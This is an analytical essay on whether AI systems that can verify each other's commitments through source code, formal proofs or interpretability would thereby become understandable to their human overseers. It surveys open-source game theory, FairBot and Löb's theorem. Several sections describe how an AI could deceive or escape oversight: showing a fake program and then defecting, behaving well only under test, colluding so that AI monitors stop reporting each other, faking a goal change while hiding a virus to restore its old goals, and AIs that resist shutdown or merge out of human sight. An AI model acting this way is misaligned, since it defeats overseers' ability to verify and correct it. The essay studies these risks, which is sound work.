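# Would AI systems that are legible to each other also be legible to people?

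## What it means for an AI to be legible, and to whom

An AI system is legible to a reader to the extent that the reader can establish facts about it, such as what it does, how it works or what it will do next. The people who oversee AI systems (developers, auditors, regulators) want legible systems because they need to see problems in order to correct them. AI systems that deal with one another may also benefit from legibility, because an AI that can prove it will keep a promise can enter agreements that would otherwise be too risky for the other side. Game theorists have shown that simple programs can reach such agreements by reading each other's source code. If advanced AIs come to prove facts about themselves to each other, their human overseers might learn a great deal as a by-product, or they might learn nothing, because a proof that a machine can check may not be one that a person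 can understand.

### A system, a reader and a fact

Legibility is how well a particular reader can establish a particular fact about a system. Calling a system legible is incomplete without naming the reader and the fact, just as calling a town "near" is incomplete without saying what it is near to.

Philosophers of science reached a similar position by studying the opposite notion, opacity. In 2009, Paul Humphreys defined a system as opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything that matters for explaining it. Zednik (2019) applies this definition to AI in *Solving the Black Box Problem* and concludes that no system is opaque in itself. His example is a bank's software for judging loan risk. A teller has to know which details to enter and which output to pass on, while the engineer who maintains the software has to find and adjust the variables in between.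 An examiner has to establish whether the whole system complies with anti-discrimination law. The software can be perfectly clear for the teller's purposes while remaining opaque to the examiner.

A later definition, by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, focuses instead on justification. As *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) quotes it, a process is opaque to someone who lacks access to the steps of its justification and cannot survey them all. A person can have access to the steps without being able to survey them, for example when a whole argument is stored on their hard drive but has too many steps to read.

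Experiments on language models have not defined legibility consistently. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) reports that some earlier studies defined it by whether a weak checker can catch bad answers, and others by whether a human can follow the text, often with an AI judge in place of the human. The paper's own test gave small models the opening portions of reasoning that 12 larger models had written on mathematics, science and logic problems, and recorded how often the small models then reached the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, ranked eleventh on this measure, and Kimi-K2-Thinking, third in accuracy, ranked first. Overall, accuracy had a weak negative correlation (−0.39) with usefulness to a weaker reader. The result shows that a capable system's reasoning can be good enough for the system itself and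 still leave out what a weaker reader needs, though it applies to people only by analogy because the readers were small models.

Whether an AI is legible depends as much on which fact about it someone is trying to learn as on who is trying to learn it. Ilango's *Gödel in Cryptography* gives the example of a zero-knowledge proof, which can show that a Sudoku puzzle has a solution without revealing anything about the solution.

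### Checking and understanding

A reader can establish a fact without knowing why it holds. Someone who borrows a neighbour's key can check that it opens the front door by turning it in the lock. That check is sound, but it covers only one key in one lock. A locksmith who knows how the cuts in the key lift the pins in the lock can also predict which other keys would open the door, and may notice that a sharp tap would open it without a proper key.

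Checking a claim means establishing that it is true, with or without knowing why. Understanding it means knowing why well enough to predict new cases and to notice what the claim leaves out. In mathematics the gap between checking and understanding used to be narrow, because people mostly checked a proof by understanding it, but AI has widened that gap. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes in his newsletter a 2026 account of an AI system that proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a statement about the limits of quantum computing. The system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and the proof passed a step-by-step check by the program Lean. Clark commented that people still have to work out what such results mean.

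### Two AIs and a data centre

Suppose that two AI systems, A and B, run in the same data centre for different owners. Each has more work than processors, and each could seize capacity from the other whenever it got the chance, at a cost to both. They agree to split the computing power, 60 per cent to A and 40 per cent to B. No court or administrator enforces the agreement. Before A gives up its chance to grab more, B has to establish three things, and A owes B the same in return:

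1. B's program will keep the split.
2. The program that B has shown is the one that B is running.
3. Nothing outside that program will later override it.

Whether B's program is ordinary code or a neural network affects how hard it is to show that it will keep the split. Ordinary code consists of explicit instructions. A scheduler might contain a line that makes B's next job wait once B has used 40 per cent of the hour's processor time, and a competent reader can work out what that line will do. A neural network has some code too, but its behaviour comes mostly from its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them. Developers choose the network's general design and training procedure, but training sets the weights. Zednik points out that developers can usually look up any weight and are still often the first to ask for an explanation. This is because the weights interact in ways that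 nobody can trace by hand, and what a network has learned need not map neatly onto single weights. Interpretability is the research that tries to explain in human terms what happens inside such a network.

Much of the early discussion of AIs reading each other's source code was about ordinary code. In *Joey Marcellino's Shortform*, Marcellino objects that the "source code" of an advanced AI is likely to be a neural network, and that proving things about it may then take more computation than anyone has. A commenter on the same page agrees that this is true for now but doubts it will stay true of systems that have been improving themselves for a long time.

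The strictest evidence B could offer is a formal proof, an argument written in a logical language so exact that a program called a proof checker can verify every step. Lean is the best-known system built around a proof checker. A reader who trusts the checker doesn't need to read the proof, but does need to read the specification, the exact statement of what the proof is supposed to establish. Suppose the specification is "in every hour, B's jobs use at most 40 per cent of processor time". B could meet it and still cripple A by flooding the network cables they share. The checker would correctly accept the proof, because the specification doesn't mention the network. Someone who understood how the data centre works would have spotted the omission.

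A valid proof about a program does not show that the program is the one running. In a comment on *Proof of Collusion*, an online essay about secret cooperation between AIs, Nisan Stiennon describes how an AI could exploit this. It writes a short cooperative program, presents it as its own source code, waits for the other side to cooperate, and then defects. The proofs about the short program are valid, but the AI is running a different one. A contributor to the forum discussion *How could AIs see each other's source code?* makes the more general point that the code running on a machine is an empirical fact, so an AI has to learn it by observation. One AI might copy the contents of another's memory and reconstruct the code from them. Stiennon suggests combining secure enclaves (sealed areas of a processor that can be used to verify the code inside them) with audits of the factories that make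 the chips. Mathematics can provide some of the evidence, but some has to come from the hardware.

The last requirement, that nothing outside the program will override it, is harder still, because it concerns everything except the program itself. Detailed logs could convince A that the agreed program is running, but not that B is running nothing else, as another contributor to *How could AIs see each other's source code?* observes. He suggests that if A knows B's total computing power, A can insist that B use whatever the agreed program does not need on puzzles that are slow to solve and quick to check, leaving nothing for a secret program. The reply was that B may know a faster way to do the work than A expects, and so keep some capacity back.

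An AI could also make itself fully transparent after it had already changed something in its surroundings, as Leskelä notes in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*. For example, B might have left instructions with a separate system to take over the processors next month. A would then inspect B and find an honest program, but the split would still fail.

### Two kinds of reader

Two kinds of reader, peers and human overseers, have an interest in whether B keeps the agreement. A peer, such as A, is another AI system of roughly similar ability that is party to the agreement. A human overseer is a person or institution responsible for watching and correcting the systems.

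The peer's most obvious advantage is how much it can read. A gigabyte of plain text holds about 170 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute, forty hours a week, would need more than five years to read it all, and could keep only a handful of its ideas in mind at any moment. A peer could process the same file in a small fraction of that time. A peer can also run experiments, because software is easy to duplicate, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) stress in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They list mutual simulation among the possible routes to trust between AIs. If B hands over a copy of itself, A can run the copy in a closed-off environment, test it on a thousand shortages and emergencies, and compare the results with what B does in practice. The forum post *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* expects less from this, arguing that containing a capable AI for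 testing will be hard for AIs for the same reasons it is hard for people.

Differences in concepts may separate the two readers more than differences in speed do. Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin* that an AI's thoughts use different concepts from human ones and would not translate well into anything people could understand, even if people could see them. If he is right, extra reading time would not help. But A and B could also differ in their concepts, which would make A hard for B to understand. Leskelä points out that humans share an evolutionary history and are strongly adapted to social coordination, whereas AIs that different developers trained by different methods might lack this common ground and might be worse than people at getting others to believe them.

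People have resources that a comparison of raw ability leaves out. They can run software such as a proof checker, which gives the same result whether a person or an AI starts it. They also tend to control the data centre, where the operators can meter the electricity, open the cabinets and examine the chips. The operators may therefore be better able than A to tell which program is actually running, since A can observe only what B or the operators allow.

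So the two readers' abilities overlap without coinciding, and facts about B can fall into any of four groups.

| | People can establish it | People cannot establish it |
|---|---|---|
| **A peer can establish it** | What share of the processors a forty-line scheduling program allots to B | Whether a specification gigabytes long, in concepts that A and B devised, leaves B a way to cheat |
| **A peer cannot establish it** | What B wrote in its full reasoning, when B's developer keeps the text and gives outsiders a summary | How a network with billions of weights will act in conditions unlike any that anyone has tested |

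The entry for peers only concerns what a specification means, not whether a proof is valid, because a person with a proof checker can establish validity too. Software moves many facts from the right-hand column to the left, but it doesn't help people as much in judging whether the proven statement was the one worth proving.

Whether an AI is legible only to people depends on who has access to its reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues had to leave GPT-5, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and Gemini-3-Flash out of their study because the companies' interfaces supply only summaries of those models' reasoning. An outside AI would also see only the summaries, while staff at the developer could read the full text. Another AI given the full text would probably read it faster than the staff do.

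Some facts about an AI may be illegible to both people and other AIs, since a more powerful reader does not always understand more. Leskelä gives the example of the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. People, with about 86 billion neurons each, have mapped the worm's wiring and spent years trying to emulate it, but they still don't understand most of how it works.

### Where the question came from

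The comparison between verifying an existing AI and building a new one goes back at least to *trade or merge?* (Wei Dai, July 2008), a message to an early mailing list on advanced AI about how two AIs might best cooperate. Dai began with companies, which can either trade or merge. Companies that trade pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of those costs but adds the permanent expense of making managers and staff serve the owners' interests.

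Dai thought merging would not have that drawback for AIs. The two would build a third AI that pursued a weighted average of their goals, and would transfer all their information and assets to it. Each would have to verify only once, during construction, that the new system would pursue the agreed goals, which he thought would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. In the data centre, A and B would stop trying to inspect each other, build a successor C, and hand it the processors. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a single one. Later, in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, he judged it likely that AIs will coordinate more easily, and on a larger scale, than humans can.

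The 2008 message concerned what AIs could verify about each other and left out human overseers, whose absence later became a worry. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that people cannot take part in agreements between superintelligent AIs because people cannot reason reliably about such systems' code. He expected twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with each other but not with humanity. That forecast assumes that AIs can read each other where people cannot. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* disputes this, arguing that with current interpretability, AIs reading each other's code would be like humans trying to coordinate by looking at one another's brain scans.

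This exchange has produced three views. The first is that AIs with a strong reason to be transparent to each other would rebuild themselves in simpler and cleaner forms, which Leskelä considers possible, and that people could then read them too. The second, which *Proof of Collusion* sketches, is that AIs would send each other enormous proofs in compact cryptographic form, so that each could verify the other's promises but people could not follow what they had sent. The third is that AIs would stay opaque to everyone, including each other, and would make deals through something easier to verify than themselves, such as a small program that acts as a delegate or a successor that they build together.

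## How one program can prove to another that it will cooperate

The idea that an AI could gain by letting another AI read it comes from a branch of game theory in which the players are computer programs. Each program reads the other's source code before it chooses what to do. This lets two programs keep an agreement they would otherwise break, even if no court can enforce it and they will never deal with each other again.

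### Why both players defect

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. In the data centre, cooperating means keeping to the agreed split, and defecting means grabbing processors. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with A's score first:

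| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Either way, A gains one point by defecting, and B loses two. B faces the same choice, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would get 2 by cooperating. Game theorists call a pair of choices a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone, and mutual defection is the only one in this game. Promising to cooperate doesn't help, because A still gets more by defecting, whatever B does.

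The argument assumes that A's choice cannot affect B's. That assumption fails if B can read the program that will make A's choice, because B can then respond differently to different programs.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the game in which each player submits a program instead of a move. Each program receives the other's source code as input and then chooses its player's move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

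Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates if the other program's code matches its own character for character, and defects otherwise. If A and B both submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. Neither player has a reason to switch, so cooperation is stable even in a game played only once. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so reading each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

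A person can follow this program in a few seconds. The program only compares two texts, which requires no understanding of either, so it would work just as well on code that nobody could read.

The weakness is that the match has to be exact. Critch points out that adding a comment, a note for human readers that the computer ignores, to one copy makes the two programs defect against each other. The same program written once in C++ and once in Python would also fail the test. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would then have to judge every program on the list in advance. Running the other program to see what it does also fails, because two programs that each begin by running the other never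 finish.

### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

Barasz and colleagues replaced the comparison with a proof. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. A real computer cannot search for ever, so Critch's version considers only proofs of up to k characters. In plain words, the whole program is:

```
Read the other program's code.
Search all texts of up to k characters.
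If one is a valid proof that the other program
    will cooperate with me, cooperate.
Otherwise, defect.
```

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) writes out the simplest possible search, which generates texts in alphabetical order and runs each through a proof checker. If the opponent always cooperates, a short proof of this exists, so FairBot finds it and cooperates as long as k is large enough. FairBot defects against a program that always defects, because no proof of cooperation exists if the logical system proves only true statements. Under the same condition, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only after proving that the other program will cooperate too.

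If k is large enough, FairBot also cooperates with a copy of itself, though this is much less obvious. A's program will cooperate if it proves that B's will, and B's will cooperate if it proves that A's will. To prove that B cooperates, A apparently has to prove that B proves that A proves that B cooperates, and so on without end, which would not fit into k characters. It seems, then, that both searches should run out and both programs should defect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and after about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95 per cent predicted defection.

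The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let P stand for "both programs cooperate", and let □P stand for "P has a proof". Löb showed that if a logical system can prove □P → P, meaning "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. The same holds for any other statement, so a system can prove that a statement's having a proof would make it true only if it can also prove the statement. This is surprising because one might expect a trustworthy system to be able to prove □P → P for every statement P.

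For two FairBots, □P → P follows directly from the code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that if a proof of cooperation existed, the program's condition would be met and it would cooperate. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable. Both programs' searches find the proof, so both cooperate.

The theorem can look like a trick, because P seems to come from nowhere. Its own proof depends on a sentence that refers to itself, which logicians have a standard method for constructing. Call it Ψ: "If this sentence has a proof, then both programs cooperate." In symbols, Ψ is equivalent to □Ψ → P. The argument that Critch and colleagues outline then has three steps:

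1. Suppose that Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove □Ψ. Ψ and □Ψ together give P. Any proof of Ψ can therefore be extended into a proof of P, or □Ψ → □P.
2. The programs' code gives □P → P. Combined with the first step, this gives □Ψ → P. But that is exactly what Ψ states, so the system has now proved Ψ.
3. Since Ψ has a proof, □Ψ is true, and Ψ and □Ψ together give P.

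The programs avoid an endless chain of "A proves that B proves" because a single finite sentence that refers to its own proof replaces the whole chain. Neither program has to assume without proof that the other will cooperate.

The result is cooperation only because FairBot looks for a proof of cooperation. Critch and colleagues also study a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other when k is large, even though it sounds more generous than FairBot. The argument is the same, with "defect" in place of "cooperate".

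Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of the proof, so it does not show that a program that gives up after k characters will find one. In 2016, Critch proved a version with limits. Let p(k) be the statement that two FairBots with limit k cooperate. Suppose the system can prove, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. Then the system has a single proof, of fixed length, that p(k) is true for every k above some threshold. Applying that proof to a particular k adds little more than the digits of k, and even a billion has only ten digits. For large enough k, the proof of p(k) therefore fits within the limit.

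The bounded theorem also removes the need for exact copies. It covers any two programs that each cooperate once they find a short enough proof that the other will, even if their code differs, so an added comment no longer prevents cooperation. Barasz and colleagues had already shown, for programs without limits, that two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use different logical systems.

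### What a person can read and what a machine has to do

The 95 per cent of people who predicted defection had understood all five lines of FairBot and still got the outcome wrong. Specialists make such mistakes too. One exercise that Critch and colleagues mark as easy concerns a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will defect". Their answer is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for large k, the first program defects against every opponent. If it found a proof of the "if" statement, it would defect. "I cooperate" would then be false, and in logic an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, so by Löb's theorem a proof exists, whatever the opponent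 does.

Searching for a proof in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof, and Duclaux and colleagues call it computationally impractical. Checking a proof takes far less computation. Critch and colleagues observe that if the search happened to try the right proof first, both programs would finish in a tiny fraction of a second. Two real AIs would therefore do better to give each other proofs than to search for them.

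FairBot also gives other programs a reason to be legible, because it cooperates only with programs whose cooperation it can verify within its limit. It defects against a program whose "spaghetti code" is too tangled to analyse, even if that program would have cooperated. Critch and colleagues suggest that a population containing FairBots might evolve until every member rewards cooperation that is easy to verify, though they leave the conditions for this as an open problem. But "easy to verify" here means that a proof of at most k characters exists. They estimate that a billion characters would fill about 200,000 pages, so a program could meet that standard and still be impossible for a person to follow.

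### When programs see only part of each other

Reasoning about such programs by hand is laborious and error-prone, so Duclaux and colleagues rebuilt the theory in Lean. The researchers designed the definitions and the statements to be proved, and language-model agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code over about two months. The project also settled a question that Critch and colleagues had left open, by showing that when FairBot meets its mirror image, FairBot defects and the more generous-sounding program cooperates. Hardly anyone will read the proofs in full, but people can still be sure what these short programs will do. If they trust Lean's checker and the existing logic library that the project builds on, they need to examine only ten further definitions.

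The same paper also models programs that do not see each other's full code. An AI might know only how another responds to some questions, or that both come from the same company. Each program receives a probability for each opponent it might be facing, and its caution level sets how sure it must be before it cooperates. At a caution level of 0.8, a program cooperates only if it is at least 80 per cent sure that its opponent is one it would cooperate with if it knew exactly which program it was facing. The paper measures transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

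They tested a library of eight programs, including FairBot (which they call DupocBot), its mirror image, programs that always cooperate or always defect, and several that simulate their opponents. Programs scored 2 each if both cooperated and 0 if both defected, while a lone defector scored 3 and its victim −1. They varied transparency in steps of 0.01 at nine levels of caution. For each combination they identified the equilibria, and they simulated populations in which programs with above-average scores became more common.

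At full transparency, every simulated population ended in complete cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. FairBot was the only program that appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium. At partial transparency, cooperation appeared abruptly. With a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. Less cautious programs could cooperate at lower transparency. With a caution level of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 when the information reflected how programs behaved and 0.07 when it reflected how similar their code was. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

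These thresholds apply to eight short programs in one game. Some of them also rest on an assumption, because the outcomes of two pairings of these programs depend on an unsolved problem about how long a proof has to be to show that a search has failed. The researchers assumed one answer for the main results. When they repeated the analysis with the other, cooperation still prevailed at high transparency, but no longer through a single threshold.

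A theorem in the paper may apply more widely than the numbers. If each player can change what its program does without changing what the other side observes, the equilibria are those of the ordinary game, however much the other side observes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players then defect. The paper's example is an AI that others know only through tests. If it can tell a test from a real situation, it can behave well in every test and defect afterwards.

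Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation between AIs as a danger. Some safety methods have one AI check another's work, and if each has an incentive to report the other, cooperating means that neither does. The researchers therefore suggest controlling how much such systems can learn about each other. Their model doesn't include a person reading the programs, and its transparency level measures only how much information one program has about the other. Two programs could therefore be fully transparent to each other while the people responsible for them learned nothing.

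### When people and language models wrote the programs

In 2013, members of an online forum held a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament for programs that could read each other's source code. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* lists 21 entries. The top three ignored their opponents' code and chose their moves at random, the winner with a bias towards defecting. They were partly lucky. When a reader reran the tournament 100 times and averaged the scores, the winner came third and the other two came sixth and seventh. But programs that analysed code often did badly for reasons that had little to do with game theory. One entrant's program simulated its opponents and crashed whenever an opponent used a common command that behaved differently inside the simulation. Another participant thought that people who wrote elaborate programs had prepared for other elaborate programs and mishandled simple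 ones.

One commenter on the results cited Rice's theorem, which implies that no method can work out what every possible program will do. He concluded that analyzing an opponent is sure to reveal something useful only if its author wrote it to be easy to analyze. FairBot's successes in theory depend on such opponents. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) calls formally verifying a program written by a hostile author hopeless in practice.

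Language models are better than the 2013 entries at reading unfamiliar code, though they don't prove anything about it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies that people had written for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6 per cent of the time. The researchers then removed the comments and replaced the names in the code with random strings, and it was still right 84.2 per cent of the time. Comments and meaningful names are there mainly to help people, and the model lost little accuracy without them. Even so, it was wrong about one scrambled program in six, which may be too often for an AI deciding whether to give up its chance to seize processors.

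The researchers also had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each pair submitted new programs ten times, and before each resubmission a model could read its opponent's previous program. The first programs made the most use of the opponent's code while playing. Later ones relied mostly on the history of moves. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Between submissions, the models still reacted to each other's code. A judge model classed only 9.9 per cent of the later programs as showing no reaction to the opponent's previous one.

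This is weak evidence for the kind of cooperation that Löb's theorem makes possible, because players in a repeated game can sustain cooperation without reading any code, by punishing defection in the next round, and because Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used no formal proofs. Their results do show that models can write code meant mainly to mislead an opponent that reads it. Only models instructed to deceive did this often, and they did not score much better than the rest. In simulated competition over many generations, a population of deceivers was stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and so was a population of cooperators.

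In Glass's game, each player's strategy is a short document in ordinary English instead of code. One player has a sum of money and either shares it equally or keeps it all, depending on what the other player's document says. A language model acts as judge and decides how each strategy applies. Of nine strategies, the one that scored highest shared only with players that would share with it, which is FairBot's rule without the proof. The strategy that always shared came eighth, and the one that always took came last. Rewording a document need not break cooperation the way rewriting a program did for Tennenholtz, but the judge can misread it. A player gains about five times as much from being shared with as it loses by sharing, so players have a strong incentive to write documents that others will not misread. People can read the same documents. But the documents are reliable only because the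 game's rules have the judge make every player do what its document says.

### From a few lines of code to billions of weights

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue that submitted code is easier to oversee than the network that wrote it, because people can inspect, test and sometimes verify the code. But in their experiments, the researchers ran the submitted program themselves, so it was certain to be the one that played. Kimi K2 could replace its program after every round, and the old program's code didn't reveal what the next one would do. In the data centre, A would likewise need to find out whether B's network will replace the program it has shown.

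Critch and colleagues think that their results could extend beyond programs that search for formal proofs. A reasoner must be able to represent numbers and computations, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and reason about those derivations and the resources they take, all of which they regard as features of general intelligence. These requirements apply to the AI doing the reading, but the AI it reads must also be one that it can prove the right statement about.

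For FairBot, that statement is □P → P, and it follows from a single instruction to cooperate if the search finds a proof. A person can point to that line, and a machine can use it as the first step of a formal proof. A frontier model's weights contain no such line, and no existing proof search could derive the statement from them. Duclaux and colleagues say the main remaining task is to bridge the gap between their "toy programs" and large neural networks, and they hope interpretability will help. Until someone can prove □P → P about a neural network, no one can use Löb's theorem to show that the network will cooperate.

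## The view that AIs legible to each other would be legible to people

For AIs to make deals as FairBot does, either neural networks would have to be replaced by systems that are easier to analyse, or someone would have to build far better tools for analysing neural networks. On the optimistic view, people would benefit either way. Arguments for this view differ over whether people would get an explanation of how an AI works, a claim about it that they can check, or a tool for investigating it themselves.

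### Competition could favour clean designs

In his 2019 post *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai describes merging as combining the AIs' utility functions. A utility function gives each possible outcome a score, and an AI that follows one chooses whatever it expects to score highest. Suppose AIs A and B agree that their successor C will add 60 per cent of A's score to 40 per cent of B's. One plan for the data centre scores 10 for A and 2 for B, and another scores 7 for A and 8 for B. The totals are 6.8 and 7.4, so C picks the second plan.

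Critics objected that a neural network's goals might be in a form that nobody can write down. Dai replied in the discussion that the AIs only need to isolate the parts of their networks that produce the scores and build a system that optimises a weighted average of the outputs. He thought they would probably still have to look inside those parts to settle the weights. In the example, if A secretly doubled all its scores, C would switch to the first plan, by 12.8 to 11.6.

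Some AIs might have goals too entangled with the rest of the network to isolate. Dai expected them to lose to AIs with cleanly separable goals, which could merge and coordinate better. He saw no reason why these competitors could not be nearly as intelligent. He also made a broader argument that does not depend on utility functions. Developers can explore many more kinds of mind than biological evolution did, and they will favour minds that coordinate well because coordination is an advantage, unless this means giving up something they value more.

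This would give people a partial explanation. They would know which part of C holds its goals, and they could run that part on outcomes they chose, such as the operators shutting C down. But that part could itself be a network with billions of weights, and then people would learn its scores only for the outcomes they thought to try.

The weakest premise is that AIs have to merge with unrelated AIs to win. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (June 2019), Dai himself described how copies of a single AI could take over much larger parts of the economy than any company now owns. The copies could coordinate easily without explicit utility functions, for example because they all serve the same person. A developer with a million copies of one illegible network would have little reason to pay for a legible design.

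Even if clean designs won, people might be able to read an AI's goals but not change them. Dai warned in a 2019 post that an AI that lets people shut it down or alter it seemingly could not merge with one that doesn't. Competition that rewards merging would then put AIs that people can control at a disadvantage.

In the same post, Dai responds to an older hope that people could benefit from arrangements AIs make for themselves. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people could live safely among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace with the same laws that protected people's property. Dai wrote that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. People could likewise fail to benefit from AIs' legibility to each other if the AIs verified each other by a method people could not use.

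### AIs could redesign themselves to win trust

An AI might also choose a cleaner design for itself because it gains from being trustworthy. Leskelä defines commitment ability as an agent's ability to give others the same picture of its future behaviour that it has itself. If current training methods lead to highly capable AIs, she expects the early ones to have little of this ability, because they may be as messy and opaque as human brains. Later AIs might understand the foundations of intelligence better than human researchers do and rebuild themselves in a more compact form, and the prospect of more trade might be enough reason to do so.

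Leskelä mostly leaves aside commitments to people, but Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine an AI that makes its goals legible to people first. The AI wants only to make paperclips and realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. Promising to look after them would not help, because they would know it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it changes its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' wishes, because it expects to make more paperclips that way. It then realises that they may suspect a pretence, so it rewrites the code that computes its goals to make it much easier for people to understand. A plain-language description of the goals would be the same before and after this rewrite.

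Miller and colleagues also explain why such transparency might spread. Once others know that an AI could make itself visibly honest, they will distrust it if it doesn't. The paper compares this ability to a spell that forces its caster to tell the truth. If anyone could cast it before a business negotiation, declining would look suspicious.

A redesign like the one in the story would give people an explanation of what the AI is trying to do. But the redesign depends on the AI needing people's trust, and in the story the AI needs the programmers' trust only because they can turn it off. Miller and colleagues accept that an AI far more powerful than everyone around it would have no such reason to change. Leskelä expects the redesign to come late, when AIs understand intelligence better than people do. By then people may no longer be able to turn them off.

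Other AIs might still demand transparency, but perhaps a narrower kind. Miller and colleagues suggest that a community of AIs could submit their code to a program that reveals their utility functions "but nothing else". An AI may also prefer to keep some secrets. In one of the paper's examples, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If everyone knows the AI cannot lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever that is true, so its silence reveals a weak castle, which the attacker destroys. If the AI can lie, the attacker cannot tell whether the castle is strong and only raids the fields. The AI may therefore do better on average by keeping the ability to lie.

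An AI would serve its original goals even better if it could fake the change. Miller and colleagues describe one way to do this, in which the AI really changes its goals but hides a virus near its code that later restores the old ones.

It is also unclear whether a design that satisfies a peer would make sense to a person. Leskelä discusses one reason for hope, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that many different models can perform the same prediction task well, so some of them are probably understandable. Leskelä doubts that this carries over to general intelligence, especially when AIs compete on efficiency, and adds that an elegant design need not be interpretable. Dividing an AI into separate modules may not help much, because the AI could use trustworthy-looking modules in underhanded ways. That doubt also applies to Dai's separable goals.

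Most importantly, Leskelä cautions that the relation between interpretability and the transparency that commitments need is "not well defined". Someone might be able to interpret an AI's decisions but not to simulate or verify what it will do in a particular negotiation. Conversely, a proof far too long for a person to follow could give A all the assurance it needs about B, even if no one can explain B.

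### Tools for verifying AIs could serve people too

*Proof of Collusion*, an essay by Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, describes a protocol in which AIs analyse their own networks and exchange proofs that they will keep their promises. One respondent argues that the ability to do this would help people. The respondent expects formal verification of neural networks to be extremely hard, but thinks anyone who could do it at scale could also do much deeper interpretability, which would make AI safety far easier.

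To prove that B will keep to 40 per cent of the processors, software would have to establish how B's weights determine how many it uses. The same software might also be able to establish other things about B. The operators could use it to find out whether B would ever resist a shutdown, which A may have no interest in knowing. They could choose the questions themselves instead of relying on whatever A and B decided to prove.

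In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicts that early AIs will be messy, so they will have to reason about each other's code by looking at behaviour and using the same kinds of tools and reasoning strategies as people. He also thinks it plausible that AIs will learn much of how to think by predicting humans, which would narrow the gap between human and AI concepts that worries Yudkowsky. But he concludes that reading code is unlikely to matter much for early cooperation between AIs. If so, deals between AIs would not create much demand for better tools during the period when AIs' tools are most similar to people's.

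The argument's weakest premise is that a method that works on AIs that want to be verified would also work on other AIs. Programmers find it much easier to prove things about software written to be verified than about an arbitrary program. B might likewise design itself to make one particular proof easy, or rely on private knowledge of its own design. The resulting tool could then work on B but fail on an AI that has no interest in deals, which may be the one people most need to examine.

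Such tools may also come too late. The reply's author expects them only after people have either aligned superintelligent AI or gone extinct. Existing tools fall well short even on easier tasks. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that none of the leading verifiers can guarantee the safety of a deployed network, because they prove limits on the network's output under exact arithmetic, and real computers round numbers.

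### People could run the same checker

Even if AIs stay unreadable and interpretability makes no progress, people might still be able to take part in the deals, because they can run a proof checker without being as intelligent as the AIs. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that people write a specification with AI's help. An AI then writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification, and a checker not written by an AI accepts or rejects the proof. The checker can be short enough for people to inspect. The one for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, is only 300 lines of code.

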